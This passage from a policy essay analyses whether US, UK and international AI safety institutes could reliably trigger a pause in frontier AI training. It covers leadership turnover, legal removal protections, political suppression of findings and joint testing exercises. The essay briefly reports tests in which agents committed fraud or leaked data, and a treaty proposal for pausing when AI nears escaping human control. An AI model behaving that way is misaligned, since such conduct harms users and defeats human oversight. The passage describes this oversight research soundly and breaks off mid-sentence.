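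Britain is much less neutral between the United States and China. UK AISI tested Kimi K3 with CAISI and put its name to a report that did not identify the American models. It has also needed the US government's consent to access new American models, so a Chinese developer would have good reason to see it as an American partner.

UK AISI would probably be a fairer referee among American companies than CAISI. That advantage could shrink if the British government's policy of building national AI capability succeeds, because Britain would then have its own frontier developer to protect.

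## Whether institutes created by ministers and presidents last

Frontier developers plan data centres and training runs years ahead. They will plan around a trigger only if they expect it to still exist, and to follow the same rule, when the danger arrives.

Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance (an invented figure) that the government abolishes the institute or rewrites its rule. The chance that the trigger is still in place after *t* years is then 0.8ᵗ, or about 51% after three years and 33% after five. A developer facing a pause therefore has a good reason to stall, by asking for more tests or going to court, in the hope that the next government drops the rule. It will expect its rivals to stall too, so it will again have a reason to keep racing.

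Institutes created by ministers and presidents are most at risk when a new president or party takes office. CAISI and UK AISI are each about three years old, and each has been through one such change.

### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on October 30, 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute within days to help carry it out. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute remained because the department, rather than the order, had created it, as part of NIST. But this also meant that the next commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could change it without a vote in Congress. In June 2025 he renamed it and gave it new tasks, with more emphasis on American competitiveness.

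CAISI's leadership was even less stable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director, and the White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House did so because it discovered he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

His successor, Chris Fall, probably looked like a safer choice because he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that a department official said the appointment had been interim from the start. Officials expected to name a new director within weeks, but the Associated Press found that the post still had no permanent holder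 in November.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head of CAISI since Fall left. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as director on July 6, two weeks earlier, so he was still new to running NIST when he took over CAISI.

The second renaming, in autumn 2026, probably matters least, because it doesn't seem to have been a judgment on the institute. Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence" in September, according to the Hindustan Times, and other agencies adopted the term. The National Science Foundation's page about its funding of AI research, for example, is titled *Super Intelligence*.

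### What survived

Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden years. Paul Christiano, whom Biden's commerce secretary appointed head of AI safety in 2024, still held that job. The interagency testing taskforce had also survived and grown.

After Fall's resignation, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* named five AI companies that worked with CAISI, up from two at the start of 2025. NIST also reports a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI systems during federal procurement.

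Despite June's ban on publishing model assessments, NIST has issued guidance under the institute's newest name on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and testing. The guidance is useful to developers, but it doesn't include the kind of finding about a particular model that could start a pause.

The testing team has lasted much better than its leadership or its mandate, though even this is somewhat doubtful because the Associated Press mentions departures without saying how many. A trigger needs a stable mandate as much as it needs good testers. One rewriting in three years is far too little data to estimate a rate, but if mandates were rewritten once every three years on average, a mandate would have only about a 37% chance (*e*⁻¹) of lasting the next three years unchanged.

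An institute can also survive but be left out of government work in its own field. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI, although finding such vulnerabilities is close to CAISI's core work.

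The administration kept CAISI partly because government testing already had Republican supporters. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the Republican-controlled committee approved a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar centre, though it never became law. The industry also wanted testing, and by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

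### UK AISI under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded UK AISI in November 2023. Labour won the July 2024 general election under Keir Starmer and kept the institute, and by November 2026 it was advising Andy Burnham. It has never had a statute, so it had no more legal protection than CAISI.

UK AISI's budget, far larger than CAISI's, pays for staff and research that other departments would struggle to replace. But a large budget is partly a result of political support, so it can't fully explain that support. It can also be a target for a finance minister looking for savings.

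The UK institute has had cross-party support. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, so the new government wanted more oversight than the old one had provided, though it had not passed such a law by late 2026. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director in 2026, had advised Sunak on AI. The Labour government was apparently comfortable with him, whereas the White House would not tolerate a CAISI director who had worked for a company it disapproved of.

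A minister who wanted to close UK AISI would meet resistance from colleagues who rely on it. Transformer reports that the institute contributes to regulators' work and is a partner of the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

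A British election replaces ministers and their political advisers but leaves nearly all other officials in place, while a new American president fills thousands of posts.

Cross-party support seems to explain most of what happened in 2024. An institute's usefulness may matter more in the long run, because it depends less on what a particular party thinks about AI. The British institute's survival is weaker evidence that such institutes last than it looks, since no government opposed to its work has yet come to power. CAISI has arguably survived such a government, though with a different mandate.

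Both institutes also survived as advisers with no power to stop anyone. OpenAI risked little by supporting CAISI, because CAISI had no power over its releases. A body whose findings could halt a training run for months would face opposition that neither institute has faced, and it would probably need stronger protection than goodwill.

### What a statute can protect

The usual proposal for making an institute last is to establish it in law. Transformer argues that codifying CAISI would help to insulate it from politics, make it hard for a hostile administration to abolish, and provide stability that might attract talented staff. The argument holds for the institute's existence, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day and a commerce secretary can rewrite a mandate with a press statement, but repealing an Act takes both houses of Congress and the president's signature (or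 enough votes to override a veto).

It is less convincing about the rest:

| What the trigger needs | What an American statute can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Stop the president from abolishing the institute alone | Officials can ignore it or give its work to another body |
| The same rule | Fix its duties and the thresholds it applies | Congress can amend them, and officials can interpret them narrowly |
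| Money | Authorise a budget | Congress must still appropriate the money |
| A qualified head | Set qualifications and require Senate confirmation | The president picks the nominee or leaves the post vacant |
| Expert staff | Create posts | Layoffs, hiring freezes and resignations can empty them |

An authorisation sets how much Congress may spend on a programme, and a separate appropriation provides the money. In June 2026 some lawmakers wanted to authorise much more for CAISI, but a House rule limited them to the appropriations committee's ceiling of $20 million.

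CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, shows that a statute may do little to protect an agency. Congress established CISA in 2018, and it still exists, but it has had no Senate-confirmed director since Biden left office. TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* describes two years of layoffs, resignations and frozen programmes, and reports that many of its longtime partners no longer trust CISA to help them.

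The Senate must confirm CISA's director, which contributed to the vacancy. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, waited more than a year and withdrew in April 2026. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA* reports that Senator Ron Wyden had blocked him until CISA released a report on telecommunications security. Senators can use confirmation to get information from an administration, which might help an AI institute but may also leave it without a permanent head.

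Still, an agency can survive a vacancy at the top. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has earned respect in both parties. The law limits how long he can serve without a nominee. That limit applies to posts that require Senate confirmation and apparently does not cover Raman's at CAISI, so Raman could serve there in an acting role indefinitely.

These are objections to relying on a statute alone. An institute without a statute can suffer everything that happened to CISA and also be abolished. The Super Intelligence Force, which now coordinates federal work on AI, has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. A later president could presumably dissolve it as easily as Trump announced it.

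### Whether Congress can protect the director from dismissal

For most of the past century, Congress could give an agency stronger protection by putting it under several commissioners with fixed terms, whom the president could dismiss only for a good reason. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). An AI regulator set up the same way would have been an obvious choice to trigger a pause.

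The U.S. Supreme Court largely closed off that option in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the FTC. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but Trump gave none of those reasons and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

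Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president.
2. Officials who use that power do so on his behalf, so he must be able to dismiss them at will.
3. An agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The FTC does this when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them.
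4. The president may therefore dismiss its commissioners without giving a reason.

Roberts argued that this keeps officials accountable to the president, and the president to the voters. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" in her dissent, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

The ruling matters for a future institute with real power, but not for CAISI's present leadership, because no law protected Burns from dismissal. A body that ordered developers to stop training would be acting against private parties, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its head. If Congress tried to protect the head, a court would probably strike down that protection and leave the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court did in two earlier cases. The institute would keep its powers, but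 the president could replace its director.

There are exceptions. On the same day, the Court allowed Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, to stay in her post while her case continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interprets that ruling as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history. It would be hard to make a similar case for an institute created in 2023.

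A more promising exception covers bodies that exercise no executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished enforcement from powers that are merely investigative and informative. Congress might therefore be able to create its own testing body with a protected director, as long as the body only investigated and reported, but nobody would then have to act on its findings.

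A law under which such a body's finding obliged somebody else to issue the order would resemble the arrangement the Court considered in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which Roberts cites. Congress had told the comptroller general, whom the president could not remove, to work out budget cuts, and had required the president to order those cuts. The Court held that the comptroller general was exercising executive power, even though the president signed the order.

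By the same reasoning, an institute whose certificate automatically started a pause would probably need a director whom the president could dismiss. The Court relied partly on the judgment that the comptroller general had to exercise, and deciding whether a model is dangerous takes much more. A rule based on a simple measurement, such as the computing power used in a training run, might avoid this requirement.

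This is a serious problem for using an American institute as the trigger, because the feature that makes a finding effective also removes the best legal protection for the person who makes it.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum before a board acts, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. It can also prescribe the agency's procedures. But the service warns that such rules might stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. They therefore seem better suited to preventing a rash pause than to protecting a necessary one. For example, a president who disliked pauses could leave seats empty until the board lacked the quorum to declare one.

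The legal protection of ordinary staff is also unsettled. A legal scholar quoted by the ABA Journal found it notable that the majority made no exception for civil-service protections, although other precedents still support them. If those protections weakened, a president could dismiss the testers as well as the director.

Britain has no equivalent obstacle. Its courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament could give UK AISI's director a fixed term and protection from dismissal. A later government with a Commons majority could repeal the Act, but it would have to argue for the repeal in public, whereas today a minister could close the institute by an administrative decision. The EU AI Office's supervisory role is set out in a regulation that the Commission cannot change without the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. That makes the role legally more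 durable than CAISI's or UK AISI's, though the Office is the least experienced tester of the three.

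## Political override and the unequal blame for pausing and not pausing

A president who dislikes an institute's finding doesn't have to dismiss its director. He and his officials can prevent the finding from having any effect, which is easier and attracts less attention. This is political override, in which elected or appointed officials suppress, delay, ignore or reverse a finding. It has four main forms:

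- *Blocking publication.* Officials stop the institute from releasing the finding, so rival developers, legislators and voters don't hear about it.
- *Controlling the reporting line.* Officials see findings before anyone else does, and can ask for more tests or milder wording.
- *Ignoring the finding.* Officials receive it and do nothing.
- *Reversing a pause early.* Officials lift a pause before developers have met the conditions for ending it.

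### The halt to CAISI's publications

In early June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources said the halt would last while the administration carried out the president's June 2 order on AI testing. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government.

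The reason was apparently national security. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House did not give this reason on the record. Its spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

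A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards could help attackers do the same before the developer fixes the problem. That is a reasonable argument for delaying some reports and cutting details from others, but it doesn't explain why CAISI could publish hacking results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and its developer can't fix the copies people already have, so those results could help an attacker more than results about a closed American model.

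Rivalry within the government may be part of the explanation. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, according to the Hindustan Times story. Others were annoyed that the June order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, objected to the halt in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones and where DeepSeek's models were insecure. He supported the administration's security work and asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI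 Models* (2026), presents publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. The letter does not discuss any pause, and the administration could have addressed much of its argument by publishing only reports on Chinese models.

The halt seems to have continued after the original reason for it had ended. The agencies finished the testing framework at the beginning of August, but in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped.

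Withholding a finding may be the most damaging form of override for a trigger, because rival developers can't stop work in response to a finding they never hear about. Budd notes that the June order also lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. One official could therefore prevent a finding from starting a pause without disputing it.

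### An informal line to the White House

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that CAISI's staff answer informally to a White House office. It based this on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but an informal arrangement makes it possible. If a White House official calls to suggest another round of tests, the delay looks like ordinary scientific caution and may leave no record. Testers who expect such calls might also soften their drafts in advance.

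Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some merit, because a finding can lead to an order only if it reaches somebody who can issue one. But the reporting line that delivers a finding quickly also lets officials stop it. An institute could reduce this risk by sending each finding to the White House and the relevant congressional committees on the same day, so that nobody could quietly ask for a different version.

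### Ignored findings and early reversals

Officials can ignore CAISI without breaking any law. If Transformer is right, CAISI's tests had little influence on the June order that restricted an Anthropic model. Officials could also leave a model unrestricted after CAISI had found it dangerous.

No industry-wide pause has yet happened, so none has been reversed early, and the June order is the closest case. Lifting it probably wasn't an override, since Anthropic had improved its safeguards by then. But no conditions for lifting the order had been published, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Lutnick had lifted it too soon. Without published conditions, a real override would also be hard to recognise.

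The president also rejected the May draft of the testing order hours before he was due to sign it. According to a former official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, the administration's earlier attacks on AI regulation had left it with few options. A pause would be much harder to reconcile with those attacks than voluntary testing would be.

### What the president said in September

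Trump's statements in September 2026 suggest how he might respond to a finding in favor of a pause. On September 13, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had backed slower AI development, he told reporters that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). A few days earlier, he had dismissed fears of human extinction.

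On September 29, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He described a race with China that would have a winner and a loser. Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan* adds that he wanted companies to regulate themselves and thought the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation.

These statements imply that disaster is very unlikely and that pausing would be very harmful. Someone who believes this would refuse a pause even if voters blamed him fairly for every consequence, although better evidence might change his mind. But the statements are an imperfect guide to what he would do, since his administration shut down Fable 5 within about a day of a specific warning.

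### Why an official might wait even when a pause is worthwhile

An official who takes the danger seriously may still prefer to wait. A pause has visible drawbacks, such as lost revenue, a falling share price and delayed products, and everybody knows who ordered it. If it prevents a disaster, critics can point to the absence of harm as proof that the pause was unnecessary. This creates a blame asymmetry, a difference between the blame an official expects for a needless pause and for a harm that a pause would have prevented.

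Suppose that an institute estimates a 10% chance of a loss of 100 if training continues. A pause would cost 5 and would prevent the loss entirely. (All these numbers are invented.)

- For society, waiting has an expected cost of 0.10 × 100 = 10, and pausing costs 5. The pause is worth it.
- The official expects blame for the whole cost of the pause but for only 30% of the loss, because people will also blame the developer, the attackers and bad luck. He compares 0.10 × 100 × 0.3 = 3 with 5, and waits.

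Let *a* be the share of the pause's cost for which the official expects blame, and *b* the share of the loss. With a cost of *C* and a loss of *L*, he will pause only when the probability *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{C}{L}$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, the threshold is 5/100, or 5%. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3 it rises to about 17%. Between those two figures, the official waits when society would be better off with a pause. (The earlier rule, *C*/(*C* + *L*), gives the same 5% if *L* is the loss minus the 5 that the pause would have cost anyway.)

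The official can believe the institute's estimate completely and still wait, without being cynical or ignorant. More precise tests therefore wouldn't remove the problem unless they raised the estimated probability above 17%.

### Evidence from disasters and elections

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The tactics he described include keeping a difficult issue off the agenda, passing the decision to somebody else, and adopting a rule that makes the decision automatic. A politician could keep a pause off the agenda by stopping a testing body from publishing. But the other two tactics suggest that he might welcome a trigger, because he could blame the pause on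 the institute or the rule.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured how American voters respond to spending on natural disasters. They combined results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief, which helps people after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control. Their model controlled for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election year and the incumbent party's previous vote, so the estimates depended mainly on how spending changed within a county.

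The president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county when disaster relief spending there rose from $1 to $10 per person. Preparedness spending had an effect on the vote that was close to zero and not statistically significant. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

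Government spending was roughly what this would predict. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, about 16 times as much on relief. The study can't prove that voters' behaviour caused the imbalance, but the imbalance is consistent with politicians responding to what wins votes.

Three features of the study affect how well it applies to an AI pause:

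- It shows that voters gave no credit for prevention. It doesn't show that they punished it. A pause would probably be less popular than a flood barrier, because it takes something away from identifiable companies and customers.
- Disaster damage had no statistically significant effect on the incumbent party's vote. This fits a low value of *b*, though voters may be more forgiving about a hurricane than about a model that the government had been warned about.
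- Voters rewarded only relief that came as direct payments to individuals, and did not reward collective relief such as debris removal. So the invisibility of prevented damage can't be the whole explanation. A pause pays nobody directly either, so the result still gives an official little hope of being thanked for one.

More recent research is more encouraging about voters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that voters want more money for both. Legislators were still more willing to fund relief, and seem to have misread their constituents. The two studies may be compatible, because people can favour preparedness when asked and then forget it when they vote. Either way, the asymmetry depends on the blame officials expect, so an official who wrongly believes voters will punish a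 pause has the same reason to wait as one who is right.

### When a published warning makes waiting riskier

A public warning can reverse these incentives. In January 2015 the National Weather Service forecast that New York City could get two feet of snow or more. Governor Andrew Cuomo closed the subway overnight, its first closure for snow. Central Park got about 10 inches. Some people complained, but the forecast gave Cuomo a defence, and a forecaster in New Jersey publicly apologised for his office's prediction. If Cuomo had kept the trains running and a heavier storm had stranded passengers, the published forecast would have been the main evidence against him.

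Something similar may explain the speed of the June order. If officials had ignored the warning from Amazon's chief executive and an attacker had then used the flaw, the warning would probably have become public, along with their names.

The table applies the formula to several situations. *C* and *L* are still 5 and 100, and all the shares of blame are invented.

| Situation | Share of the pause's cost (*a*) | Share of the loss (*b*) | The official pauses above |
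|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame for both | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| The finding stays secret | 100% | 30% | 17% |
| It stays secret, and the harm would probably come after he leaves office | 100% | 15% | 33% |
| The institute publishes the finding | 100% | 90% | 6% |
| The institute publishes it and recommends a pause | 50% | 90% | 3% |
| A pause starts by default and he must cancel it | 40% | 100% | 2% |

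Blocking publication therefore hides the finding and also makes it less risky for an official to ignore. The last two rows show the opposite danger. An official might accept a pause at a probability of 3% or 4%, when the expected loss is smaller than the cost of pausing, because refusing would be too risky for his career.

People also take warnings less seriously if most of them turn out to be false. In the earlier example with ten test runs per model, about three-quarters of the institute's declarations were mistaken. An official who ignored three of them without consequences would look sensible, and people would blame him less for ignoring the fourth. A weather service can regain trust after a bad forecast because it makes new ones every day and anyone can check them by the next morning. An AI institute would issue few warnings, and nobody could easily tell whether an ignored warning had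 been wrong or the world had been lucky.

### A duty to publish

The simplest remedy is a law requiring the institute to publish each finding within, say, 14 days. Budd's phrase "to the extent possible" would be too weak, because the officials who want to suppress a finding would decide what was possible.

To address the security objection, the law could have the institute publish one sentence saying whether a named model had crossed a threshold, and send the methods and results only to cleared officials and legislators. That sentence would tell attackers very little. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level of hacking ability, so it evidently didn't consider this kind of information too dangerous to release. If the finding concerned a flaw that the developer could fix quickly, the institute might delay publication until the fix was made, up to a fixed limit.

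A duty to publish wouldn't stop officials from interfering before a finding became final. They could ask for more tests, cut the institute's budget or discourage it from testing a particular model. Requiring the institute to publish the start date of every evaluation might help, since people would notice if a result never appeared.

### A duty to explain a refusal

Officials could remain free to refuse a pause if they explained the refusal in writing. The explanation could follow the format five Democratic senators requested on August 3, when they asked the administration to clarify its policy on limiting access to advanced models. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they wanted an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators were complaining about unpredictable restrictions, but the same format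 would work for explaining a refusal to pause.

A letter from five senators doesn't oblige anyone to answer. Even a legal duty could produce an empty statement about how closely the administration is working together. The law would have to say what the explanation must contain, for example:

- whether the official accepts the institute's estimate of the danger, and if not, why not;
- what he thinks a pause would cost;
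- which narrower measures he will take instead, and by when;
- when he will review the decision.

Voters, journalists and investigators could then read the answer if the harm occurred. This modest remedy works only on officials who expect to be around for the consequences. It is easier to defend than an automatic pause because officials could still refuse for good reasons.

### A default pause

A stronger rule would start the pause automatically unless a named official cancelled it. For example, developers might have to stop training seven days after a finding unless the commerce secretary signed a cancellation and published the reasons. The secretary could then avoid a pause only by publicly taking responsibility for cancelling it.

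The closing of American military bases shows how a default can overcome political resistance. Closures saved money nationally but eliminated jobs in particular districts, so few members of Congress were willing to vote for them. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list, which the president had to accept or reject as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days. Congress never did so in any round under that law. The precedent is encouraging, but it is limited because the closures still needed the president's approval and, unlike an AI pause, didn't have to happen within days.

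Because a default pause takes effect automatically once a finding is issued, it gives officials a stronger reason to prevent the finding from being issued. It therefore needs to be paired with a duty to publish. Another problem is that courts in the United States would probably insist that the president be able to dismiss whoever issues the finding.

The rule could also shift the unequal blame onto the institute. Its director would be seen as responsible for every pause, and might start to demand more evidence than the danger warrants. A threshold fixed in law would partly protect the director, who could say that he had only reported a measurement.

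The length of the default matters too. If the pause continued until somebody cancelled it, a nervous official might let a needless one run for months. If it expired after 30 days unless renewed, an official could end a necessary pause by doing nothing, which brings back the original asymmetry. A short default seems better, because it would allow time to repeat the tests and decide properly. The institute could be required to report again before the pause expired, so that an official who let it lapse would do so with a new finding already published.

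### The democratic case for keeping an override

Elected officials should probably keep some power to refuse or end a pause, because voters can remove a president or a government that weighs the risks of AI badly against its benefits, but they can't remove a testing team.

Elected officials may know things that the institute's testers don't. For example, intelligence agencies might have learned that another country was about to use a comparable model in an attack, and defenders might need a better one to stop it. The institute could also be wrong, and somebody must be able to end a pause once that becomes clear. If nobody could cancel a pause, a new government would have a popular reason to abolish the institute and might do so.

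But this argument supports only an override that voters can see. They can't hold a president responsible for rejecting a warning if he kept it secret, or if an official had it rewritten before anyone else saw it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center similarly told the Associated Press that officials should explain decisions of such consequence "in the public eye". On this view the president could cancel a pause if he signed the cancellation and gave his reasons, but he would have no right to block the finding.

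## A network of national institutes as a joint trigger

A president can stop his own country's institute from publishing a finding but has no authority over institutes abroad. This is an argument for a joint trigger, under which every participating government would have to make its developers pause if enough institutes in different countries agreed that a model was dangerous. The institutes already have an international network, although its members set it up for a more modest purpose.

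### What the network has agreed to do

The network began with the Seoul Statement of May 2024, in which governments promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become founding members, and Kenya took the remaining place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair, according to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) by the standards body ANSI. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China was absent.

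The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members' first agreement on risk, describes a good assessment as one that is actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and that involves many kinds of experts and interest groups. The passage on "actionable" assessments comes close to describing a trigger, because it suggests defining in advance how much risk is tolerable and linking that to particular measures. But the members "retain flexibility" to apply their own assessments and to weigh risks against benefits as they like, so they have no common threshold.

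In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, which should build public trust and help people adopt AI.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members agree testers should state their objectives beforehand, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give the uncertainty of their results. The members did not settle whether testers should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. A trigger would need one, because nobody can choose a sensible threshold without an idea of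 the harm that could follow from crossing it.

At its 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs (UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). The network has never claimed that it can halt a developer or certify a model as safe, or that its members must act on a joint result.

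### What the joint tests found

The network had published three joint tests by October 2026, the latest from July 2025, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on the same public tests. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9% and the American institute 96.4%. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

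A reading test produced a wider gap, this time because the teams had deliberately prompted the same model in different ways. The American team gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and it measured a score of 82.7. Singapore's team measured 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80 on that test, one institute would have voted for a pause and two against.

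Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The multilingual part of the exercise, published as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), tested whether two open-weight models kept to their safety rules in ten languages. An AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. The people and the AI model disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the languages, and almost 19% of the time in Japanese.

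The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language that tested whether two models would commit fraud or leak private information. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Two further models acted as judges. Their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. Each result came from a single run.

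A separate part of that exercise measured hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the simulated computers had faults in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

The members said they were studying how to test agents and that the scores were secondary. They also withheld the models' names. Both choices make sense for research, but to trigger a pause jointly, the members would have to name a model and defend its score against the developer's objections.

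### Agreements between pairs of countries

Some institutes cooperate more closely in pairs. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop tests together and exchange staff. Britain also has an agreement with Australia.

The July 2026 report on Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes is the closest thing so far to the finding that a joint trigger would need. It named a recent model and gave its scores, but the model was Chinese. The memorandum also didn't protect Britain's access to new American models in September 2026.

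### The parts of a joint trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that is the closest existing proposal to a joint trigger. The treaty would set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Auditors would examine any model above the threshold, along with its developer's security and management. A network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

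In an earlier version of the proposal, in an essay for TIME, governments would order the pause. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once the institutes decided that AI had come too close to escaping human control. This version seems more realistic, since most institutes have no power to give orders.

It would need four things:

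- *A shared test.* Every institute must measure the same ability under rules agreed beforehand, including the prompts, the token limit and the method of scoring. The pilot shows how much these details matter.
- *A shared threshold.* The members must agree on the result that counts as dangerous.
- *A voting rule.* The treaty must say how many institutes have to find that a model has crossed the threshold.
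- *A duty to act at home.* Each government must promise to stop its own developers within a fixed time, and must have a law that allows it to.

The threshold would be hard to agree on. Scholefield and colleagues found that existing proposals for limits on training computation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. The essay in TIME suggests letting developers continue if they can show that the risk of losing control is below 0.002% (1 in 50,000) a year, which it says is the standard for nuclear reactors. Testers would need about 150,000 years of trouble-free operation (3 ÷ 0.00002), added up over all copies of the model, to establish such a rate with 95% confidence by observation alone. A developer would therefore have to rely on theoretical arguments for safety, which the institutes might judge very differently.

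*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to waiting for any such threshold, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. It argues instead for conservative limits on AI development from the start. A joint trigger based on tests works only if the institutes detect the danger while there is still time to stop.

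### How many votes

Take six institutes. Each has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm over a tolerable one. (The figures are invented.) If the institutes judge independently, the chance that at least *k* of them vote for a pause is

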